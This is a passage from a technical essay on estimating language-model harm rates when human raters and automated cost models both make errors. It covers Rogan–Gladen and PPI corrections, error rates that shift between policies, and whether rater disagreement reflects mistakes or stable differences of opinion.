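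But the low rate doesn't limit how much harm the workers missed. The true rate can be as high as 2.45% divided by their sensitivity, which is the share of harm they caught. That is 2.7% if they caught 90% of the harm, 4.9% if they caught half and 12% if they caught a fifth.

Assuming that raters have the same error rates for both models narrows this range. Raters can't flag 53.08% of all responses unless they flag at least that share of the harmful ones, so their sensitivity must be at least 0.53. Beaver-v3's true harm rate would then be at most 4.6%, and the true fall at least as large as the reported 50.6 points. The assumption fails if training removed blatant harm and left subtler harm that raters tend to overlook. Even then, if about half of Alpaca-7B's responses were truly harmful, raters would have had to miss about 95% of Beaver-v3's harmful responses for the true rate not to have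 fallen. Rater error is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but Beaver-v3's true harm rate could be several times the reported rate.

Checking some of the unflagged responses would settle this more directly. If experts examined 300 randomly chosen unflagged responses and found no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate among unflagged responses would be about 1%, which would put the policy's true rate below about 3.4%.

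### A cost model that flagged nearly everything

Pandit and colleagues compared the Safe RLHF cost model with their CS-RLHF cost model on 1,000 human-labelled responses from Safe RLHF's test data. For this test, they trained the CS-RLHF model on Safe RLHF's training data.

| Human label | Responses | Flagged by Safe RLHF cost model | Flagged by CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 466 | 422 | 22 |
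| Unsafe | 534 | 534 | 526 |
| All | 1,000 | 956 | 548 |

The Safe RLHF cost model classified 95.6% of responses as harmful, while human raters labeled 53.4% harmful. For noisy labels to explain the whole gap, 422 of the 466 "safe" labels would have to be wrong, and the raters would have caught only 56% of the harmful responses. Two raters who made independent errors at that rate would agree on 53% of labels, but raters agreed on 82% in the larger BeaverTails release.

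A more realistic amount of noise hardly changes the result. If a tenth of these "safe" labels were wrong, as the research team's checks on BeaverTails suggested, about 419 of the responses would really be safe. The cost model classified at most 44 of them as safe, so its specificity would be at most 10.5%, compared with 9.4% if every label is correct. About 81% of the "safe" labels would have to be wrong for its specificity to reach 50%.

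Raters can share errors, so their agreement alone can't rule out noise on this scale, but results from a second dataset make it less plausible. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Pandit and colleagues ran a Safe RLHF policy on it, and human reviewers judged that the policy handled 400 of the 450 prompts correctly. The number was 32 according to the Safe RLHF cost model's scores.

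Yet the result also conflicts with the tests by Dai and colleagues, whose cost models matched 84.5% to 95.6% of human verdicts, compared with 57.8% in the table above. Noisy labels can't easily explain this difference, because both tests used labels from the same project. The training loss alone can't explain it either, because the cost models that scored well used it too.

The scores in the later test may all have been too high, for example because of a different model version or input format. That would produce the same pattern, with every unsafe response flagged along with most of the safe ones. Checking how well the raw scores rank unsafe responses above safe ones would test this. If they rank them well, raising the threshold would remove most of the false alarms.

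The CS-RLHF cost model matched 97% of the labels, above the BeaverTails ceiling of about 90%. This raises the same questions as the high accuracy of the first Safe RLHF cost model.

These error rates determine how much of a true difference between policies each cost model shows. For the Safe RLHF cost model as tested here, Se + Sp − 1 is 0.094, so a true difference of 10 percentage points between two policies would appear as 0.9 points. For the CS-RLHF model it is 0.94, so the same difference would appear as 9.4 points. Even so, the CS-RLHF model would flag 7.0% of responses from a policy that people find harmful 2.45% of the time, if its error rates stayed the same.

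### Correcting with a labelled sample

A developer can run a cost model on every response and have people label a random subset. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides methods for combining an automated judge's outputs with human labels into those that estimate the judge's error rates and those that don't. The Rogan–Gladen correction is in the first group. It uses the labeled subset to measure the cost model's sensitivity and specificity against the human labels, then uses these to correct the cost model's flag rate.

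Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips that step and corrects the average difference:

harm rate = cost model's rate on unlabelled responses + (human rate − cost model's rate on labelled responses)

If the cost model flags 7.0% of the unlabelled responses and 7.2% of the labelled ones, and people flag 2.5% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 7.0 + (2.5 − 7.2) = 2.3%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

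harm rate = human rate + λ × (cost model's rate on unlabelled responses − its rate on labelled responses)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the cost model.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also proved that for yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The table applies their formulas to a policy with a human-labelled harm rate of 2.45%, using the CS-RLHF cost model's error rates, 1,000 labelled responses and 20,000 unlabelled ones.

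| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.73 points |
| PPI | 0.69 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.49 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.33) | 0.41 points |

Two of the corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the cost model would. When harm is this rare, most of the model's flags are false alarms, and correcting for them adds more noise than the extra 20,000 responses remove. With the best λ, those 20,000 scores improve precision as much as about 440 additional human labels would.

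Lee and colleagues derived when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming that sensitivity equals specificity and that the number of unlabelled responses is unlimited. For the correction to do better, the cost model must be right at least 85% of the time if half of the responses are harmful, and at least 98% of the time if 2% are.

PPI++ requires the developer to estimate λ from the labelled responses. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make PPI++ worse than human labels alone when the cost model's scores and the labels are weakly correlated. For normally distributed data with n labels, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2) to avoid this, or 0.14 with 50 labels. Estimating λ can also fail when harm is rare. A random sample of 50 responses from a policy with a 2.45% harm rate has a 29% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which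 case the estimated λ and the estimated harm rate are both 0.

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that harm is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flag rate with the same formula as before, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. With the CS-RLHF cost model, a 5% limit on the true rate becomes a 9.4% limit on the flag rate before the margin is subtracted. If the error rates come from the 1,000 responses in the table of flags and the cost model scores 20,000 new ones, a policy passes at the 5% significance level only if its flag rate is below 7.8%. In tests on several datasets, including Safe RLHF's, Feng and colleagues found that versions of PPI detected safe policies more often than their method, but they prefer to use error rates because these show how good a judge needs to be.

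### When error rates change between policies

A developer may have to use human labels from one policy to correct the harm rate of another. Suppose the developer has labels only for a base model, where people label 53.08% of responses harmful and the CS-RLHF cost model flags 54.5%. PPI then subtracts the difference, 1.4 points, from the flag rate of any other policy. For a safer policy, this lowers the flag rate from 7.0% to 5.6%, but people would label only 2.45% of its responses harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 2.45% because it requires only that the cost model's error rates stay the same, whereas PPI requires the average difference between the labels and the cost model to stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirm this advantage in simulations.

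Rater error rates can also differ between policies. Suppose policy A refuses dangerous requests in one sentence, while policy B discusses the topic at length but leaves out anything harmful. Raters may have a specificity of 0.97 on A's responses and 0.92 on B's, with a sensitivity of 0.9 on both. If A's true harm rate is 4% and B's is 2%, the raters flag 6.5% of A's responses and 9.6% of B's, so B looks more harmful even though it is safer.

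Correcting both rates with an average specificity of 0.95 gives 1.7% for A and 5.5% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap is wider. Applying the same correction to every policy cannot change their order, as long as Se + Sp is above 1.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias. If the correction uses Se₀ and Sp₀ but the true values for a policy are Se and Sp, the corrected rate is off by

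[ π(Se − Se₀) + (1 − π)(Sp₀ − Sp) ] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)

in large samples. This is −2.3 points for A and +3.5 points for B. The ranking reverses when the difference between the two biases, here 5.7 points, exceeds the true difference of 2 points in the other direction.

Their evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and judges that decide whether an agent succeeded. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of task records but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates measured on other agents gave results that were off by −19 to +10 points. Ameur and colleagues caution that longer records may also differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

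*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated safety judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and that their accuracy varied with the model that had written the responses. Another automated judge had flagged all 6,642 responses in the study, but people confirmed harm in only 1,437 of them. Using only flagged responses probably made the sample unusually difficult, so the judges may do better on ordinary output.

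The same paper corrects harm rates by multiplying a judge's flag rate by the share of flags that people confirm. This removes false alarms but leaves out harm the judge missed, so the result is π·Se instead of π. The confirmed share also depends on how common harm is, so reusing it for another policy is no safer than reusing the error rates.

One remedy is to measure error rates separately for each kind of response. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups defined by length, type of task and number of tools used. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's records fell into groups with enough labels, and the average error was 19 points. With 4,800 labels, the error still averaged 8 points. If a policy produces kinds of response that nobody has labelled, the data alone can only give a range for the harm rate, which can be 20 points wide when such responses make up 20% of the total.

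Labelling a random sample of each new policy's responses worked much better. With labels for 12% of the new agent's records, a method closely related to PPI had an average error of about 2 points. In a separate simulation with four agents, reusing one pair of error rates never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts and gave biases of up to 24.5 points. Random sampling kept the bias below 0.3 points. It works because it doesn't require the judge to behave the same way on every policy, but the human labels still have to be right.

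### Corrections that reproduce the raters' mistakes

The Rogan–Gladen correction and PPI both treat human labels as the truth when calibrating a cost model, so with enough data they converge on the share of responses that people would flag. In the opening example, people would flag 6.7% of responses, although only 2% are harmful.

Correcting even a perfect cost model against noisy human labels gives the wrong harm rate. The model correctly flags 2% of responses, but PPI adds the 4.7-point difference between the human rate and the model's, giving 6.7%. Measured against the human labels, the model appears to have 99.8% specificity but only 27% sensitivity, because it doesn't flag the 49 harmless responses that raters flagged by mistake. With these figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula also gives 6.7%. Collecting more human labels only narrows the interval around this number. If the raters' error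 rates are known, applying the Rogan–Gladen correction a second time, now to the human rate, brings it back to 2%.

*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) describes a similar problem in studies that use labels to predict an outcome. Suppose each extra point of true severity raises the number of user complaints by 0.50. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.40, regressing complaints on single ratings gives a slope of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Methods that use human labels to correct a language model's labels estimate this weakened slope, however many human ratings they use. In the paper's data on 10,489 television advertisements, uncorrected language-model labels sometimes gave slopes closer to an estimate adjusted for human reliability than human labels did, especially for the features people disagreed on most.

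The paper's remedy uses a second, independent rater as what economists call an instrumental variable. In its basic form, the estimate is

slope = cov(outcome, rater B) / cov(rater A, rater B)

If B's errors are unrelated to A's errors and to complaints, the numerator is 0.50 × σ_T² and the denominator is σ_T², so the noise doesn't affect the slope, which is 0.50. Errors the raters share increase the denominator. If shared error has half the variance of true severity and is unrelated to complaints, the slope falls to 0.33.

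Averaging the harm rates from two raters doesn't correct for their errors. Two raters with the same error rates would both flag 6.7% of responses, so their average would also be 6.7%. To correct the rate, the developer needs information about how often the raters are wrong, for example from experts.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, combine automated scores for all items, human labels for a random sample and expert verdicts for a random part of that sample. In its simplest form, their method applies PPI twice:

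harm rate = cost model's rate on all responses + (human rate − cost model's rate on the human-labelled sample) + (expert rate − human rate on the expert-labelled sample)

Suppose a cost model flags 9.0% of 20,000 responses. In a random sample of 2,000, the model flags 9.2% and human raters flag 6.7%, a difference of 2.5 points. Experts then review 400 of the 2,000 and find 9 harmful (2.25%), while the raters had flagged 26 (6.5%), a difference of 4.25 points. Subtracting both differences from the model's 9.0% gives an estimated harm rate of 2.25%.

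The full version replaces the raw verdicts with predictions of what an expert would say, based on the cost score and the human labels. In tests on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert labels, when the ordinary human labels were informative. Raters' errors don't have to be independent. Experts can review disagreements more often than other responses, but every response in the human-labelled sample, including those the raters agree on, must have a known, nonzero chance of review.

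Chew and Williams define the correct label as the one the expert procedure would give, so any errors the experts make remain in the estimate. Expert time also limits precision. In the example, the 400 expert verdicts alone contribute a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is small enough to show that the raters' figure of 6.7% is too high but too large to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 4%.

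## When disagreement about harm is not error

Most corrections for rater noise treat differences between raters as mistakes around a single right answer. But two careful people can understand a response and the guidelines and still disagree about whether the response is harmful. If each would give the same rating again next month, a correction that removes their disagreement removes differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

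### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to get a child's passport without the other parent's consent, and the chatbot explains the procedure. One rater clicks "unsafe" by accident. Another can't tell whether a guideline against "helping with illegal acts" covers something that is legal in some countries. A third needs to know whether a court has limited the other parent's rights. Two more have none of these problems but disagree about how much the other parent's interests matter.

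The remedies are, in order, better quality control, clearer guidelines, more context, and a decision about whose judgement counts. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that ambiguity and differences in values overlap, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

Stable differences may be the most common source of disagreement. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes an analysis of offensive tweets that attributed under 1% of disagreements to sloppiness, about 15% to missing information, 20% to ambiguous text and over 65% to subjective judgement. But these figures rely on people's guesses about why others disagreed. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked two researchers to label tweets from the same collection as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and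 their labels had a kappa of only 0.26.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings provide more direct evidence. Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 crowdworkers to judge whether 50 tweets that had divided earlier raters were offensive, then to judge them again two weeks later. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 68.3% of the time and with their own earlier judgments 74.4% of the time.

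If a person departs from their usual verdict with probability p, two of their verdicts on the same tweet differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A self-disagreement rate of 25.6% therefore means p is about 15%. If everyone had the same usual verdicts, two people would also agree 74.4% of the time. For agreement to fall to 68.3%, their usual verdicts would have to differ in about one case in eight. Assuming that everyone is equally inconsistent on every tweet, inconsistency seems to cause more of the disagreement on these tweets than settled differences do.

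Someone torn over a borderline tweet may answer differently each time, so inconsistency isn't always carelessness. Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to disagree with one another but not with themselves on subjective items, and to disagree with both on ambiguous items. Their data didn't confirm this, but the test was weak because it relied on the researchers' labels for why people disagreed.

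Few researchers collect repeat ratings. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported them among more than 80,000 in a major archive of language research, and very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) had measured them. The timing of the second round also matters, because people may remember their first answers if it comes too soon and may have changed their minds if it comes much later.

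For graded ratings, researchers can divide a rating into four parts:

Y = T + R + D + E

T is the average severity people assign to the response, R is the rater's general strictness, D is the rater's settled opinion about this response, and E is a slip. If the same person rates the response again, D recurs but E doesn't. The correlation between two people's ratings across responses is σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_D² + σ_E²). The correlation between one person's two sets of ratings is (σ_T² + σ_D²) / (σ_T² + σ_D² + σ_E²).

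In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a face looks correlated at 0.37 between different people and 0.62 between repeated ratings by the same person. About 37% of the variance was therefore shared, 25% was personal and stable, and 38% was inconsistency. For ratings of gender, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.87, the personal share was only 8%. These calculations leave out how strictly each person rates overall, which is hard to interpret. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes that a high average rating may reflect a person's real impressions or just how they use the scale.

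Patterns in a single round of ratings are weaker evidence that disagreement is not error. Ford and colleagues attribute raters' disagreement about the Claude models and GPT-5 to ambiguity instead of error, partly because most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Small random errors would produce the same pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with people mostly on texts where people also disagree with each other, and infers that the texts or instructions are often ambiguous. But difficult texts also cause more mistakes, which could explain this finding too.

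*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* attributes the psychiatrists' disagreements to differences in their clinical frameworks. One psychiatrist's nearly uniform grades on one question look more like the result of a fixed standard than of repeated mistakes, although inattention could also explain them.

### Group differences and clearer guidelines

Random errors shouldn't depend on a rater's background. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which non-Black raters were more likely to call African American English toxic. It also cites a study in which people in eight countries differed widely over the harm of sexually explicit language but all considered support for mass murder very harmful.

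Such patterns suggest stable differences, but groups may also interpret instructions differently, and people within a group can disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) warns against inferring a person's judgements from their group, and notes that background explains little on less socially charged tasks. DICES contains over 2.5 million safety ratings from a diverse pool, but *DICES Dataset* (2023) calls for more work to distinguish sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

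Changing the guidelines raters receive can show how much their disagreement depends on those guidelines. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
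| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't increase agreement, and raters who had it disagreed on much the same tweets as those giving their own opinions. The detailed guidelines did increase agreement, but raters could apply them and still privately disagree with them, so the increase doesn't show that the raters giving their own opinions had made mistakes.

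Context can reduce a rater's own uncertainty, which is separate from disagreement between raters. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured both for online comments. Adding context reduced uncertainty by 25.7% for the most uncertain tenth of comments. New guidelines based on raters' discussions reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth with the most disagreement. Adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because it gave raters more to disagree about. Tests like these need a comparison group that re-rates the items without added context or new guidelines, since extreme scores tend to become less extreme when measured again.

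### Inferring raters' rules from their labels

Oesterling and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in the labels themselves. They studied 350 DICES conversations, each with safety verdicts from 123 people and a label from safety experts. A language model marked which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim, a refusal or a change of subject. The researchers then fitted rules such as "unsafe if A and B both appear" to each rater's verdicts and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels.

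Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a misunderstanding. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.

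Ratings also differed between age groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

A rater can misunderstand the task consistently, and repeat ratings would then make the misunderstanding look like a settled opinion. Fitted rules can expose such cases, but Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the rules show what raters disagree about, not why. A rater who objects to a change of subject may be reading the policy differently or may have different values. The rules are also approximate. In a test on labels from five language models, they predicted 71% to 83% of verdicts.

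### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to remove raters' inconsistency but keep their settled disagreements. They define a rater's primary label as the label they would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. Their main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments, each judged toxic or not by 4 to 10 people. The method has four steps.

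1. Estimate how often raters depart from their primary labels. If raters contradict themselves at rate r, the chance p that a label differs from the primary one is

   p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

   The data included 100,696 repeat labels, but few raters had judged the same comment more than twice. Gordon and colleagues therefore pooled comments that divided raters to a similar degree. Where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", r was 29.1% and p was 17.6%.
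2. Remove the inconsistency. If a share v of labels is "toxic", the estimated share of raters whose primary label is "toxic" is

   (v − p)/(1 − 2p)

   with negative results set to zero. For six "toxic" labels out of ten, this gives 65%. In their own worked example, Gordon and colleagues get 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic and discard the other 18%, which leaves almost the same split.
3. Draw about ten labels per comment at random in the estimated proportions. These labels form a new test set.
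4. Score the classifier against every label in the new test set, using any standard measure.

The formula in step 2 is the Rogan–Gladen correction with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1 − p. Here it corrects the share of people who consider one comment toxic, rather than the share of a policy's responses that are harmful.

The drop in performance that Gordon and colleagues report on the toxicity task, from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. Both figures are ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, where 0.5 means guessing. The best published model scored 0.95 against ordinary aggregated labels, while 0.73 is the score against primary labels of a hypothetical oracle that always gives the majority verdict. A real classifier that they tested against both kinds of label fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

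Most of the oracle's loss came from settled disagreement. It scored 0.70 against individual labels with the inconsistency left in, so removing it added only about 0.04. The size of the correction is uncertain, though. The oracle scored 0.81 when Gordon and colleagues estimated inconsistency from patterns across raters instead of repeat labels. In their test on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, the method moved the AUC only about 36% of the way to the value based on each person's most frequent label.

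They describe the oracle's score as the highest any classifier could reach, but a classifier that outputs graded scores could have a higher AUC. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so it gives the same rank to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody does. A cost model that scored responses by the share of people who object could rank them better. The yes/no oracle is more relevant to a platform that must either remove a comment or leave it up.

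Later researchers have looked for structure in the settled disagreements. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) developed NUTMEG, a model in which each item has one true label per group of raters, and each rater gives either their group's label or a careless one. They simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, models with one true label per item, including Dawid–Skene, recovered the minority's labels less accurately, but NUTMEG recovered most of them.

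In a simulation, NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single true label. A single-truth model can therefore score raters as incompetent because they disagree with others. But the simulation matched NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group shares the same opinion, which real groups rarely do. NUTMEG also overestimated how much the groups disagreed when they agreed on nearly everything.

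### Two corrections of the same ratings

Disattenuation treats stable disagreements between raters as error, so it raises a cost model's score where the deconvolution leaves most of the loss uncorrected. A hypothetical example shows how both methods can be right.

Suppose ten raters, who represent a large population, judge 100 responses. For 50 of the responses, eight of the ten have a settled opinion that the response is harmful, and for the other 50, only two do. Each rater gives a rating that contradicts their settled opinion 10% of the time. A cost model gives the first 50 responses one high score and the rest one low score, so its scores always agree with the majority opinion.

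The cost model matches a single verdict 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and its scores correlate with single verdicts at 0.48. Two verdicts from the same person correlate at 0.64, while verdicts from two people drawn from the population correlate at 0.23.

| What the cost model should match | Corrected correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A single verdict, slips included | 0.48 | 74% |
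| One person's settled opinion | 0.48/√0.64 = 0.60 | 80% |
| The population's average verdict | 0.48/√0.23 = 1.00 | 100% (with the majority) |

The deconvolution estimates the second row, and ordinary disattenuation estimates the third. Both divide by the square root of a reliability, but the deconvolution uses consistency within a person, while disattenuation uses agreement between people. The cost model ranks responses exactly as the population does on average, yet a fifth of people disagree with each of its verdicts.

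The 80% agreement figure doesn't show who disagrees. If different raters dissent on each response, every rater may agree with the cost model about 80% of the time. If the same two raters always dissent, the other eight always agree with it. Reporting agreement separately for each rater would distinguish these cases.

### Choosing a target

Before correcting an agreement figure, a developer has to decide what the cost model should predict.

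| Target | What counts as error | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| A population's average verdict | Slips and the chance of who was asked | Disattenuation using agreement between raters |
| An individual's verdict | That person's inconsistency | Deconvolution, or disattenuation using repeat ratings |
| Compliance with a written rule | Any departure from the rule | Latent-class models, or error rates measured against experts |

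The average harm rating suits a developer who wants to reduce responses that a specific population finds harmful, provided the raters are a random sample of that population. Röttger and colleagues say that capturing the distribution of opinions on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and cite a study that recruited 641 people but covered only 15 texts. Estimating only the cost model's correlation with the average takes fewer ratings per response, because disattenuation corrects for the noise in small panels.

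A filter that adapts to each user should predict that user's own verdict, and estimating how many users would object to a decision also calls for predicting individual verdicts. Such predictions tend to be least accurate for people with unusual opinions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others. Raters who had given fewer ratings were not significantly harder to predict, so collecting more ratings from dissenters may not solve the problem.

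When the target is a written rule, a sincere opinion that conflicts with the rule is an error. But we can't tell from agreement which raters follow the rule. If the same two of the ten raters always dissented and were the only ones who had understood the rule, the cost model would be wrong on every response despite its corrected correlation of 1.00. A latent-class model would normally infer the majority's labels, so someone has to check the labels against the rule.

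*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each label is based on. Reviewers could then see whether two raters had applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently. In *PAM* (2025), three raters scored each response using the same written policy and rubric, and the researchers averaged the scores without settling disagreements. Averaging doesn't establish what the policy requires when raters interpret it differently.

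### One rule or many perspectives

Röttger and colleagues call labelling by a detailed rule "prescriptive" and labelling by personal opinion "descriptive". They consider neither better in general, but the prescriptive approach has advantages for a cost model. Fine-tuning needs a single threshold between safe and unsafe, so someone has to decide what counts as harm, and a written rule lets outsiders see and challenge that decision. It also helps with quality control, because when raters disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the rule has a gap. Descriptive labels can't be checked this way, because a rater's sincere disagreement looks the same as a mistake.

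Perspectivists object to collapsing people's judgements into one label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that the variation contains information researchers should keep for training and evaluation. In the DICES data, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups rated as unsafe some conversations that the overall majority rated safe. Majority labels would hide these disagreements in both training and evaluation.

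Defenders of a single rule can reply that a majority vote is a poor substitute for a rule, and that its faults don't count against a rule that people have debated openly. They can also point out that some dissent is only inconsistency. Including every perspective also has drawbacks. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, but the added rules can only make a response more likely to count as unsafe. The combined model would therefore flag more responses, including some that many people find harmless or useful, and it would ignore any group that considered the majority too strict.

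Perspectivists answer that a rule isn't neutral either, because its writers decide whose view of harm to adopt. Röttger and colleagues accept that this can exclude marginalized people, and that even detailed guidelines leave gaps for raters to fill with their own judgement. They cite a study in which targeted instructions reduced but didn't eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

A developer who keeps individual labels can still make a single decision. If people have given their own opinions, the developer can publish a rule for combining them, such as flagging any response that at least a given share of people consider harmful. In the ten-rater example, a threshold of 50% would flag half of the responses and one of 20% would flag all of them. Anyone who disagreed with the threshold could recalculate the result, which is impossible when only the majority label is kept.

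But the same labels can't serve both purposes, because raters following a detailed rule may not reveal their own opinions, and their opinions don't show what a rule requires. Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets follow neither approach fully and serve neither purpose well. BeaverTails is closer to the prescriptive approach, since its screening test selected raters who agreed with the research team. Corrections that treat disagreement as error are therefore reasonable for its labels, but the corrected figures describe agreement with that team's idea of harm, which the public may not share.
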